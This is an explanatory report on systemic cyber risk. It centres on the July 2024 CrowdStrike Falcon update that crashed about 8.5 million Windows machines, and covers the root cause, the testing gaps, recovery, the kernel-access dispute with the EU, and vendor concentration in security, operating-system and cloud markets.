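# Catastrophic cyber risk from shared software: the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, airlines, finance and a multi-day internet failure

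## How a software fault becomes a global risk

Airlines, banks, hospitals and governments run much of their work on software from a small number of suppliers. If one of those products fails, or an attacker breaks into it, otherwise unconnected organisations can stop working within the same hour. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for Falcon, its program for protecting computers against attack. A mistake in a routine file, not an attack, caused machines running Microsoft Windows to crash. About 8.5 million devices went down, less than 1% of Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). KLM suspended most of its operations, American Airlines, Delta and United halted flights, and hospitals in Lübeck and Kiel cancelled elective surgery, according to the Goulburn Post. Banks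 and television channels went offline, and the disruption reached tens of millions of people from Brazil to Japan, according to DW's *CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled some 6,855 flights that day, about 6% of the world's schedule, according to figures from the data firm Cirium in Aviation News.

### Software that changes several times a day

An operating system is the software that controls a computer's hardware, and every other program depends on it. Windows is the usual one on office desktops, and it also runs departure boards, shop tills and many hospital workstations. Its core, the kernel, directly controls the memory, disks and processor. If a word processor fails, the kernel shuts it down and the rest of the machine keeps working. No lower layer of software can do this for the kernel, so a fault in code running there can crash the whole computer.

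Endpoint security software detects and blocks attacks on the laptops, desktops and servers in a network. CrowdStrike's Falcon does this through a small program on each computer, called the sensor, which runs partly in the kernel. At a September 2024 congressional hearing, recorded in *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers explained that a program in the kernel can see everything that happens on the machine and block the threats it finds. It is also harder for intruders to switch off, which they often try to do once inside. But a security vendor's mistake in the kernel can stop the whole machine. Ann Johnson, a Microsoft security officer interviewed for *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024), compared the effect to bad fuel passing through a car's entire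 engine.

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet from its own data centres. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known. An airline can run its booking system on their machines without owning a server. Rented machines need protection too, and Microsoft worked with Amazon and Google as well as CrowdStrike in the days after 19 July. Falcon also depends on a cloud service, run by CrowdStrike, which receives reports from the sensors and sends them new instructions.

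The vendor sends those instructions over the internet as automatic updates, which the computer installs without any action by the user. CrowdStrike ships two kinds. It releases new versions of the sensor itself fairly infrequently. Between those releases, it sends small files called Rapid Response Content, which contain no program code and give the sensor new patterns to look for or new data to collect. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike released ten to twelve content updates every day, each to all customers in one session. The file of 19 July was one of these updates, and it contained a defect that the company's checks had missed.

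Security vendors have good reasons to send updates quickly. Attackers constantly change their methods, and they have been moving faster from one compromised machine to the next. A vendor with thousands of customers can spot a new technique at one of them and protect the rest, but only as fast as it can send out the pattern. Meyers likened this to community immunity in public health. Customers can now choose to delay updates, but Meyers acknowledged that their machines rely on older threat information during the delay.

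An update channel built to protect every customer within minutes will spread a defect to every customer just as quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. According to its first review (CrowdStrike, 2024), Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected, nor were any Mac or Linux machines.

### Failing together and failing in turn

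Falcon was a shared dependency, meaning a product or service that many organisations need in order to operate, so that its failure affects them all at once. In April 2024 its customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies and 43 of the 50 states. A much more ordinary service could also be a shared dependency, for example if a single firm printed boarding passes for twenty airlines.

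The 8.5 million machines had a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail at once from one cause. People usually plan for independent failures instead. Suppose a hospital keeps a spare server, and each server has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on the same day is one in a million. If the failures instead come from a security program that both servers run, the chance of losing both is one in a thousand, the same as if there were no spare.

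In a cascading failure, by contrast, one part fails and overloads or disables others, which then fail in turn. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* emphasizes that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 is an example from outside computing. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* traces how the storm first cut natural gas production, which left gas-fired power stations short of fuel and brought down the wider electricity grid, and how the failure then spread to the water supply and the petrochemical industry.

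The crashes of 19 July were almost purely common-cause: each computer received the bad file directly from CrowdStrike, rather than from another computer as with a virus. Cascades followed as the disruption spread between organisations. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that several of the largest laboratory companies in the United States had delays or could not process results at all, so even a hospital that had never bought Falcon could be left waiting for a blood test. Varied software helps against a common cause, as does a staged rollout, which sends an update to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing breaks. Neither does much once a cascade is under way, when limiting the damage depends on spare capacity and the ability to isolate failing parts.

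Systemic cyber risk is the risk that a digital failure or attack disrupts a whole sector or economy, not only its first victims. For example, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, locked up one firm's systems and disrupted health care across the United States. Definitions differ on how severe the disruption must be. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as the possibility that a single failure somewhere in cyberspace spreads outward with catastrophic consequences. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) requires only that risk spread across interdependent systems. A day of cancelled flights easily meets the second definition but may well fall short of the first, which probably explains some of the disagreement over how much systemic cyber risk exists.

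### Accident and attack

An accidental software failure and a deliberate attack look the same to a passenger in front of a blank departure board. They soon differ, mainly in what the people who understand the fault do next.

After an accident, the people who know what went wrong want to repair it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes and published a workaround, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. An attacker withholds that knowledge, and may have damaged the backups beforehand or may strike again after the repairs. An attacker can also wait for a holiday weekend or a war, whereas a faulty update goes out whenever it is ready. Past events help more in estimating the frequency of accidents than of attacks. An update from another security firm, Symantec, also crashed Windows machines in 2007, as Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing. The frequency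 of attacks depends on what particular groups want and what retaliation they fear, so past counts are a weaker guide.

Several officials saw the outage as a preview of an attack. Jen Easterly, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, called it a "dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us", and Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, asked his colleagues to imagine what a determined state could do if a routine update could do this much. The comparison is fair in terms of reach, since one vendor's update channel affected airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents within an hour and a half. But an outsider would first have to capture that channel, which CrowdStrike already controlled, and the outage doesn't show how hard that would be.

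Accidents can also make attacks easier. CISA observed criminals exploiting the confusion of the outage to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software.

### What makes an outage severe

The harm a software failure does depends on how many people or organizations it affects, how long it lasts, how easily the lost service can be replaced, and how quickly the failure can be repaired.

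The 19 July outage hit under 1% of Windows devices, but it did wide damage, in Microsoft's account, because CrowdStrike's customers are enterprises that run critical services. A better measure is therefore the number of people and organisations that rely on the affected machines. Something close to that count exists for American hospitals. Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours, in a project to detect ransomware, so they had readings from before, during and after the outage. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Connections that share patient records had averaged six outages a day over the previous fortnight, but had 128 on 19 July, an increase that is very unlikely to be coincidence. Scans from outside cannot show whether staff found a way to keep working, and they miss any system that a hospital does not expose to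 the internet.

In the same study, the median outage of a record-sharing connection lasted 5.1 hours. In the scans of hospitals' wider networks, 58% of disruptions ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours.

How easily a service can be replaced depends on its fallback, the slower and often manual way of working that people use when the normal system is down. During the outage, some airlines handled passengers by hand. Hospitals have downtime procedures, which often rely on paper. Tully and colleagues warn that hospitals frequently prepare these procedures poorly, and that earlier research links the procedures to a higher likelihood of medical error. Some services have hardly any fallback. The outage disrupted 911 emergency call systems in parts of the United States, and a caller who cannot get through has few other numbers to try.

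If *N* organisations lose a service for *T* hours, and their fallback can carry a fraction *f* of the normal work, the work lost is about *N* × *T* × (1 − *f*). In a hypothetical case, a thousand clinics that lose their records system for ten hours, and manage 70% of their usual work on paper, lose 3,000 clinic-hours of work. The formula tends to underestimate losses from long outages because it treats *f* as fixed. In practice, staff tire, stocks run down and unrecorded transactions pile up, so losses are likely to be greater on the second day than on the first.

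Repair speed affects *T*, and on 19 July it mattered more than the speed of the original correction. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not stay up long enough to receive a fix over the internet, and at first somebody had to repair each one by hand. A company with 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, each taking 15 minutes per machine, repairs 200 an hour and finishes after 50 hours of continuous work. Automated repair sped up recovery from 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery took about ten days.

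### Where a global catastrophe begins

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the usual reference on the largest disasters, describes the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. The four quantities above measure scope and intensity but not probability. A global catastrophe must be global in scope, though some region may escape it altogether. It need not be fatal if the harm is significant and widespread.

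Bostrom and Cirkovic count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic. They exclude one that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, and deliberately leave the thousandfold range in between vague. In a review of their book, Baum (2009) shortened the definition to roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion or more, and this has become a common threshold.

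Under this definition, an event can qualify on economic loss alone, even if few people die. Both pairs of numbers equate one death with a million dollars, a rate the book gives no argument for. The dollars are those of 2008, so the same real loss would be a larger figure today. Bostrom and Cirkovic also observe that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from indirect effects on social order. Any total therefore depends on how far along the chain of consequences one counts.

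American law has its own definitions, which contain no numbers. They come from the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Senators also offered the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022), and its provisions became law that December. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its definition of global catastrophic and existential threats is looser, covering threats that may lead to either "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilisation. Critical infrastructure means systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water and finance, but the definition does not specify how many countries must lose them or for how long. Congress's list of examples starts with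 severe pandemics and nuclear war and ends with "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Cyber attacks and software failures are not on the list by name.

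## How one CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers

Channel File 291, which CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, crashed computers because of a mistake in the company's sensor software that had been on customers' machines since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, traces the fault from the February release to the July crash.

### Twenty values and a request for the twenty-first

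Windows programs often exchange data through named pipes, which are channels that the operating system opens between them. Attackers also use these pipes to link the parts of their own software, and CrowdStrike added a way to detect such use in version 7.11 of its sensor. Each time a program created a named pipe, Windows notified the sensor, which gathered text values describing the event. The sensor's Content Interpreter then compared those values with patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers had written and sent out in Channel File 291.

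A CrowdStrike definitions file listed 21 fields for engineers to fill with patterns, but the sensor's code gathered only 20 values to compare with those patterns.

For months this did no harm, because the engineers had always put a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard is a pattern that accepts anything, so the interpreter did not need to look up the value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new sets of patterns, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported a named pipe, the interpreter tried to fetch a 21st value that did not exist.

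Suppose a program keeps a list of 20 entries in memory, starting at address 1000, and each entry takes up eight bytes. Entry *n* is then at address 1000 + 8 × (*n* − 1), so entry 20 is at 1152 and the list ends at 1159. If the program tries to read entry 21, the formula gives 1160, which is outside the list and holds whatever the computer happened to store there. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. The Content Interpreter is written in C++, which does not normally check for such reads unless the programmer adds a check.

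Each entry in Falcon's list was the address in memory where the sensor had put one of the texts, so the interpreter treated the stray value in the 21st position as an address too. The crash record in CrowdStrike's analysis shows 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one. It also shows that the record for the first text begins exactly where a 21st entry would have been, so the interpreter probably picked up the length of that text, 106, with some leftover bits attached. The code's one safeguard was a test for an address of zero, which did not catch the stray value because it was not zero. The interpreter then tried to read from that address, and the processor raised a fault because there was no valid memory there.

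The interpreter ran inside a driver, a program that operates in the kernel, so Windows could not close it and keep running as it would with a word processor. Kernel drivers share memory with the rest of the kernel, and after a fault there Windows cannot rule out that other data is damaged. Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* explains that Windows halts the whole machine to prevent further harm. It then shows a blue error screen. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company designed the interpreter to recover from bad content. But the usual technique for catching errors inside a program does not work on this kind of fault.

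Microsoft confirmed the diagnosis using crash reports from customers' machines. Its *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) reports the same failed read at the same point in CrowdStrike's driver, and that the crashed machine had opened Channel File 291. Microsoft did not trace how the file's contents led to the read, so that part of the explanation, like the history of the testing, relies on CrowdStrike's own account. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competing security company, told TechTarget in *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* that he doubted CrowdStrike was being fully transparent, though he thought it had handled the crisis relatively well.

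CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) disputes some researchers' suspicion that attackers could have used the same bug to take over a machine. According to the analysis, the interpreter only compared the stray value with a pattern, so even an attacker who controlled the value could crash the computer but could not write to memory or run code. CrowdStrike says that two outside security firms also examined the claims.

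### Why the checks missed it

CrowdStrike could first have caught the mismatch when it compiled the sensor (turned its source code into a finished program). Build tools can compare such counts automatically, but CrowdStrike's did not. The company wrote the missing check on 19 July and put it into use on 27 July. It found no other pattern type with the wrong number of values.

While the sensor was running, the interpreter could also have checked that the list had a 21st entry before trying to read it. CrowdStrike added this check on 25 July. Either check would have prevented the crash. The first would have exposed the mistake before the February release. With the second, the July file would have caused only a failed lookup, and the machines would have kept running.

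CrowdStrike tested the new feature with a fixed set of 12 automated cases. Staff had chosen the patterns by hand, and every case had a wildcard in the 21st field. The feature also passed a stress test on 5 March, which checked how the sensor behaved under heavy load using patterns that matched any value. In March and April, CrowdStrike sent customers four sets of patterns, again with wildcards in the 21st field, and these worked. The preliminary review lists the stress test and these releases among the reasons for letting the July file go out. But none of them had used the 21st field, so they provided no evidence about what would happen when a file did.

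The last automatic check was the Content Validator, a program in CrowdStrike's cloud that inspects each pattern file before release. It was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definitions file specified, so it passed the July file. It did not compare the definitions file with the sensor's code, so it missed the mismatch between them.

CrowdStrike also did not require each new set of patterns to be run on a real sensor before release. It tested the first set and relied on the validator for later ones. A single test computer running Falcon would almost certainly have crashed when it received the July file.

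The remaining safeguard would have been a staged rollout, which CrowdStrike already used for new versions of the sensor. These went to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to pattern files, so customers that had held back the latest sensor still received Channel File 291 on every connected Windows machine running version 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike has since started staging pattern files too.

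Microsoft's certification also did not cover pattern files written after a driver was certified, even though the driver would read them. Before Microsoft certifies a driver, the vendor must put it through a long series of tests, and CrowdStrike submits each new sensor version with the pattern files current at the time.

### How long the file was live

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, but the events connected to it run from February to August. Times below are in UTC, so CrowdStrike's recovery figures, which it gave for 5 p.m. Pacific time, are listed at midnight.

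| Date in 2024 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor 7.11, with 21 defined fields and 20 values |
| 5 March | The new pattern type passes its stress test, and the first patterns go to customers |
| 8 to 24 April | CrowdStrike sends out three more sets of patterns without trouble |
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty version of Channel File 291 |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike replaces it with a good version |
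| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online, compared with before the update |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online |
| 6 August | CrowdStrike publishes its root cause analysis |

Local time affected which computers received the file. At 04:09 UTC it was just after two in the afternoon in Sydney, where offices were full, and just after six in the morning in Berlin, where many office computers were still off. In New York it was nine minutes past midnight. On the American west coast it was still Thursday evening, which explains why Microsoft's first account dates the update to 18 July. Servers run around the clock, so they were exposed everywhere. An employee whose laptop had been off overnight could find that it worked but that the server it relied on had crashed hours before.

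### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

The sensor saves its pattern files to the computer's disk. When a crashed machine restarted, Windows loaded CrowdStrike's driver early in the startup process, the driver read the bad file again, and the machine crashed again, in a restart loop. CrowdStrike's servers had a good version of the file, but a computer had to stay up long enough to connect and download it.

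Some affected computers recovered by downloading the corrected file before they crashed again. One successful download was enough because, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, the sensor uses the good version once it is on the disk, even if the bad one is still there. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart affected machines and, if possible, to plug them into a wired network first, because a cable connects faster than wifi.

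Where restarting failed, someone had to remove the file by hand. The usual method was to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the drivers Windows needs for basic operation and so leaves out CrowdStrike's. The technician then opened the folder of Falcon's pattern files, deleted those with names beginning C-00000291, and restarted normally. The job took minutes, but somebody had to do it at each machine, including unattended screens and laptops in employees' homes. CrowdStrike published a tool that ran the repair from a USB stick and a video showing remote workers how to do it themselves.

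Encryption made this slower. Many organisations protect their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles the contents so that a thief cannot read them. A technician who starts an encrypted computer in an unusual way may have to type in a 48-digit recovery key, which is different for each computer. Organisations normally keep these keys in a central system. If that system ran on a Windows server with Falcon, it could be down as well, and staff would have to repair it first. CrowdStrike's guidance hub gives instructions for finding keys in several common management systems and a method for recovering a computer without its key.

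Servers rented from a cloud provider have no keyboard for a technician to use. CrowdStrike told customers to detach such a server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the faulty file and return the disk to the original server. Customers could instead restore the server from a copy saved before 04:09 UTC, which was simpler but lost any data recorded since the copy was made.

On 23 July, a day after automated repair began, CrowdStrike added the bad file to Falcon's list of known threats so that the sensor would treat it as malicious software. This could free a machine from the crash loop if its network connection was strong enough, but a computer that crashed before it could connect still had to be repaired in person.

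The recovery figures in the table compare the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update, so they include machines that never received the file. If half of all sensors had crashed, for example, the 3% still missing on 25 July would have been 6% of the crashed ones. CrowdStrike gives only two points on the recovery curve and none for the first weekend, when disruption was worst. The last 1% was within the normal weekly variation, but some of those machines may still have been waiting for repair. CrowdStrike's fleet includes at least the 8.5 million machines that crashed, so 1% of it is at least 85,000 computers.

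### Why security software runs in the kernel

Most of this damage depended on CrowdStrike's decision to put the component that read the pattern files in the kernel. There are strong reasons to run security software there, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike largely agree on them. A kernel driver has the wide view and resistance to tampering that Meyers described to Congress. It can also load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs, and it works fast enough to inspect heavy network traffic.

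CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* of its use of the kernel also gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Some ransomware can write its encrypted files through a low-level route that programs outside the kernel have almost no practical way to monitor. Other vendors work in a similar way. Sophos, a British security company, says its techniques reach deep into Windows.

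Microsoft argues that vendors could still put much less code in the Windows kernel. In the design it recommends, a small kernel driver collects data and blocks threats, while an ordinary program handles updates and reads content files. If that program fails, Windows can restart it. With this design, Channel File 291 would have stopped part of Falcon but left the computer running, probably with weaker protection until a fix arrived. Microsoft has moved its own code for reading font files out of the kernel.

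CrowdStrike replies that it moves functions out of the kernel where it can do so without losing security or speed, and that Windows does not yet offer enough support to move all of them. It also still protects Windows 7 machines, which lack the newer alternatives, and ships one kernel-level sensor for every version. On macOS it uses Apple's Endpoint Security Framework, which gives security products the data they need without running their code in the kernel. These arguments explain why Falcon needs a driver, but they are weaker reasons for the driver to read frequently changed files, since Microsoft's design keeps the driver and moves only that work out of the kernel.

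### The dispute over the 2009 undertaking

After the outage, people asked why Microsoft had not closed its kernel to outside vendors, as Apple had. A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company legally could not, because of a 2009 understanding with the European Commission to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that Microsoft has. The technology newsletter Stratechery agrees, arguing that regulators had prevented a change that Microsoft had known for almost two decades was necessary.

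The dispute goes back to 2005 and 2006, when Microsoft introduced PatchGuard ahead of the release of Windows Vista. PatchGuard stopped other companies from modifying the kernel. McAfee and Symantec, then the leading antivirus firms, objected that Microsoft was shutting out its rivals while building its own security product into Windows. Symantec complained to the Commission, and Microsoft agreed to give security vendors approved ways to access the kernel.

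In October 2009, in response to feedback from security vendors, Microsoft announced that it would disclose certain interfaces that its own security products used (Microsoft, 2009). An interface is a set of functions through which one program can request services from another. The promise became paragraph 42 of a public undertaking dated 16 December 2009, in which Microsoft commits to document the Windows interfaces that its security products call on and make them available to competing products (Microsoft, 2009). If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft may instead license it privately to vendors, without a royalty.

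Paragraph 42 requires equal treatment and does not mention the kernel, so Microsoft could apparently move its own security products out of the kernel and then require its competitors to do the same. It could not easily keep its products there while excluding those of its competitors. Microsoft's security software uses kernel drivers, so equal treatment would mean giving up their advantages or finding a substitute.

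The undertaking was also less binding than the word "agreement" suggests. Neelie Kroes, then the EU's competition commissioner, welcomed it as a voluntary commitment, according to Agence Europe's *Commission and Microsoft put end to Internet Explorer saga*. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the Commission had not reached a formal agreement with Microsoft on interoperability, although other companies could enforce the promise themselves. Under paragraph 47, Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years, from December 2019, if it gave a year's notice. The document was still on Microsoft's website in July 2024, TechSpot reported.

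The Commission rejected Microsoft's explanation. A spokesperson said Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security to new threats within EU competition law. The spokesperson added that the company had never raised security concerns with the Commission, before or after the outage (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). In September the EU's top competition enforcer repeated that EU law had not made the outage worse, according to Crofts and Hirst (2024).

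David Plummer, a former Windows developer, offered a different defence of Microsoft in a video reported by Computer Weekly. Citing sources inside the company, he said Microsoft had tried to build an advanced interface for security products, but the 2009 commitment had effectively prevented it because the interface might have given Microsoft an unfair advantage. The text of the commitment does not seem to forbid such an interface if rivals can use it on the same terms as Microsoft, though the risk of a new complaint may have discouraged the company. Ian Brown, an independent consultant on internet regulation, accepted that kernel software on critical systems needs careful testing and control, but argued that a dominant operating-system company should not have the final say on controls that affect its competitors.

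The Commission has the better legal case, because the text requires equal access and Microsoft could have withdrawn from it four and a half years before the outage. Microsoft is more persuasive about incentives, since competition law would still have applied after a withdrawal, and a company with its antitrust history had good reason to expect trouble if it locked other vendors out. Internet Governance Project (2024) also argues that public policy on interoperability contributed to the incident.

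Closing the kernel would also have shifted risk to Microsoft. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, warned that if everyone relied on Microsoft for both security and Windows, a failure at Microsoft would be far worse than 19 July. Ben Thompson of Stratechery acknowledged that Microsoft could issue an update that crashed every Windows computer, but thought that no company had more reason to prevent it. Microsoft has since met security vendors to discuss kernel access, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft's Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident*. Vendors in its security programme now commit to safer releases, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*.

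### Why less than 1% of machines was enough

Microsoft published the estimate of 8.5 million in the first days of the outage without explaining its method. If that was less than 1% of all Windows machines, more than 850 million were in use. Microsoft later said that it collects only a sample of crash reports, from customers who choose to send them, so the figure cannot be a simple count of those reports and is best treated as approximate.

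On the day of the outage, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote that concentration can create fragile systems. Thompson replied that a product on 1% of Windows computers surely did not count as concentration. That 1% was a share of all Windows computers, including home laptops and school computers. If the 8.5 million crashes had struck Windows machines at random, an office with 200 computers would have lost one or two, and the affected staff could have borrowed a colleague's. But organisations normally install security software on all their machines, so a company that used Falcon could lose most of the Windows computers it had switched on, including spares.

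A few of those machines also matter much more than the rest. A hypothetical hospital might have 2,000 computers, 20 of which are servers that hold patient records and run the laboratory system. Losing 20 bedside terminals, 1% of its computers, would be a nuisance, but losing the 20 servers instead would leave the other 1,980 computers with no records to show. Falcon ran on servers as well as desktops, at more than half of the largest American companies.

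## Why so many organisations depend on the same few vendors

In 2022 CrowdStrike earned 17.7% of worldwide revenue in what the market research firm IDC calls modern endpoint security, slightly more than Microsoft. In April 2024 its customers included about 60% of the 500 largest American companies. A vendor can have a modest share of the world market while most organisations in one part of that market depend on it, so a concentration figure is hard to interpret without knowing which customers it covers and what it measures.

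### How concentrated the markets are

Microsoft has since overtaken CrowdStrike. It took 25.8% of the modern endpoint security market in 2023 and 28.6% in 2024, according to IDC figures that Microsoft published. In the wider category of corporate endpoint security, the six largest vendors took 55.2% of the $13.1 billion spent in 2022, up from 48.7% a year earlier (IDC, 2023). Even so, IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes a fragmented market with no dominant vendor, where shares vary with customer size. These are all shares of revenue, and Microsoft includes a basic antivirus program in Windows at no extra charge, so it probably protects a larger share of the world's computers than these figures suggest.

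The usual figures for desktop operating systems come from StatCounter, a web analytics company that counts page views on the sites it tracks. Windows had 76.36% of desktop page views in September 2026, Apple about 16.8%, Linux 4.54% and Google's Chrome OS 2.31%, according to Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. The count misses computers that never open a web page, such as one that only runs a departure board. The figures can also be badly wrong. StatCounter's June data put Windows at only 57.63% in North America and Linux at 10.61%, about three times its May figure, and TechSpot's *Linux just cracked 10% desktop usage in North America* (2026) suggested that automated traffic might be one reason. Galov reports that StatCounter later corrected a misclassification in its mid-2026 data that had shifted the Windows figure by more than fifteen points.

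Enterprises spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Amazon took 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The three companies also had a combined share of 61% three years earlier, when the market was two-fifths of its present size (Synergy Research Group, 2025, *Cloud Market Share Trends*).

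The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms of equal size score 100. In the cloud market, the three largest providers contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293. Oracle and Alibaba (4% each), SpaceX (3%), and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce (2% each) add 53. Synergy lists a dozen more firms at around 1%, which add 12 and bring the total to 1,358. The remaining tenth of the market belongs to firms too small to add more than about ten points, though rounding in the published shares could move the total by several dozen.

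American competition agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to judge mergers. They generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. The index is also useful for studying outages, because dividing it by 10,000 gives the chance that two dollars of spending, picked at random, went to the same supplier. That chance is about 14% in the cloud market. The chance that two random desktop page views came from the same operating system is about 61%.

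| Market | Largest supplier | What the share is a share of | Who measured it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint security, 2024 | Microsoft, 28.6% | Worldwide revenue for modern products | IDC | At least 818 |
| Desktop operating systems, September 2026 | Microsoft, 76.4% | Page views on tracked websites | StatCounter | About 6,140 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, 26% | Enterprise spending | Synergy Research Group | About 1,360 |

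The endpoint figure is a minimum because it includes only Microsoft's own share squared.

The cloud index covers only part of all computing. Cloud services ran 36% of all workloads (the jobs that organisations give computers to do) in 2025, according to an analyst at Omdia quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Companies ran an equal share on their own premises. If workloads divide up roughly as spending does, Amazon's 26% of the cloud is about 9% of all computing. Amazon's share of the cloud fell by three points in a year, but an airline that kept its booking system at Amazon throughout that year depended on it just as much at the end. The share fell even though Amazon's cloud sales rose by 39%, because the whole market grew by 55%, and some of the fastest growth was at companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computers for AI.

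### Suppliers behind the suppliers

A company can spread its purchases over many suppliers and still depend heavily on one firm. Suppose it buys ten services of equal value, such as payroll, email and booking, from ten different vendors. Its concentration index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which looks low. If seven of those vendors run on Amazon's cloud, two on Microsoft's and one on Google's, the index calculated by cloud provider is 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400. An outage of Amazon's cloud could then stop seven of the ten services together.

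Synergy's list of cloud providers includes Snowflake and Databricks, which sell data storage and analysis. Each has about 1% of the market, but both run on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The index counts them as independent firms, so it understates how much of the market would stop working if one of those three clouds failed.

Open-source components, the free code that programmers build into their own products, are even harder to see. One example is Log4j, which records what a program does. After a serious flaw was discovered in it in December 2021, security teams searched through software they had bought from dozens of vendors, because few had chosen Log4j themselves and many did not know they had it. PHP, the programming language behind most websites, is another such shared dependency. Market-share figures leave out these components because nobody pays for them.

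Concentration can also build up across markets. Microsoft is the largest supplier in two of the markets above and the second largest in the third. A company that buys Windows, Microsoft's endpoint security and its cloud depends on one supplier for all three, an overlap that a separate concentration index for each market doesn't measure.

Buyers rarely see much of this shared dependence. A company knows its own contracts, but it learns who its suppliers rely on only if it asks, and a supplier may move to another cloud provider without telling its customers. That is one reason financial regulators have begun to supervise critical third parties themselves.

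### Why buyers make the same choice

A security vendor learns from attacks on its customers, so a larger vendor learns sooner. Suppose a new technique hits one company in 10,000, at random, on its first day. A vendor with 100 customers has a 1% chance of seeing it that day, and a vendor with 20,000 has an 86% chance. Small vendors can buy threat data from others, but usually get it later. The advantage of size levels off, because a vendor with 50,000 customers already has a 99% chance and would gain almost nothing by doubling. Threat data therefore helps explain why a handful of large vendors do well, but not why any one of them should take the whole market.

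Switching security vendors is expensive. A company has to replace the sensor on every machine, rewrite its analysts' rules, retrain the analysts, and check that the new product does not block software the business needs. Some machines may be unprotected during the change. Contracts also often run for several years.

Bundling makes it cheaper for customers to stay with a supplier they already have. Microsoft sells its advanced endpoint security separately but also includes it in its more expensive office subscriptions, so the product seems free to customers who already have such a subscription, while a competitor's is an extra expense. *Endpoint Security* (2025), a market research report, also attributes Microsoft's position to its close integration with Windows and the appeal of having all security on one platform. IDC sees the same preference among buyers generally, who are using fewer vendors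 to work more efficiently.

Customers, auditors and insurers then push different buyers towards the same products. A large customer sends its suppliers a security questionnaire, an auditor checks them against a standard, and an insurer asks about their defences before offering cover. The payment card industry's standard requires anti-malware software on any system at risk from malware, and a 2021 executive order required American federal agencies to deploy endpoint detection and response, the type of product Falcon is. These requirements seldom name a brand, but a security manager who has to persuade a customer, an auditor and an insurer will find it quickest to name a product all three already know.

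Personal incentives probably matter too. A manager can blame the vendor for an outage that hits many companies at once, but will have to justify choosing an obscure product that fails only at their own.

### A hundred firms

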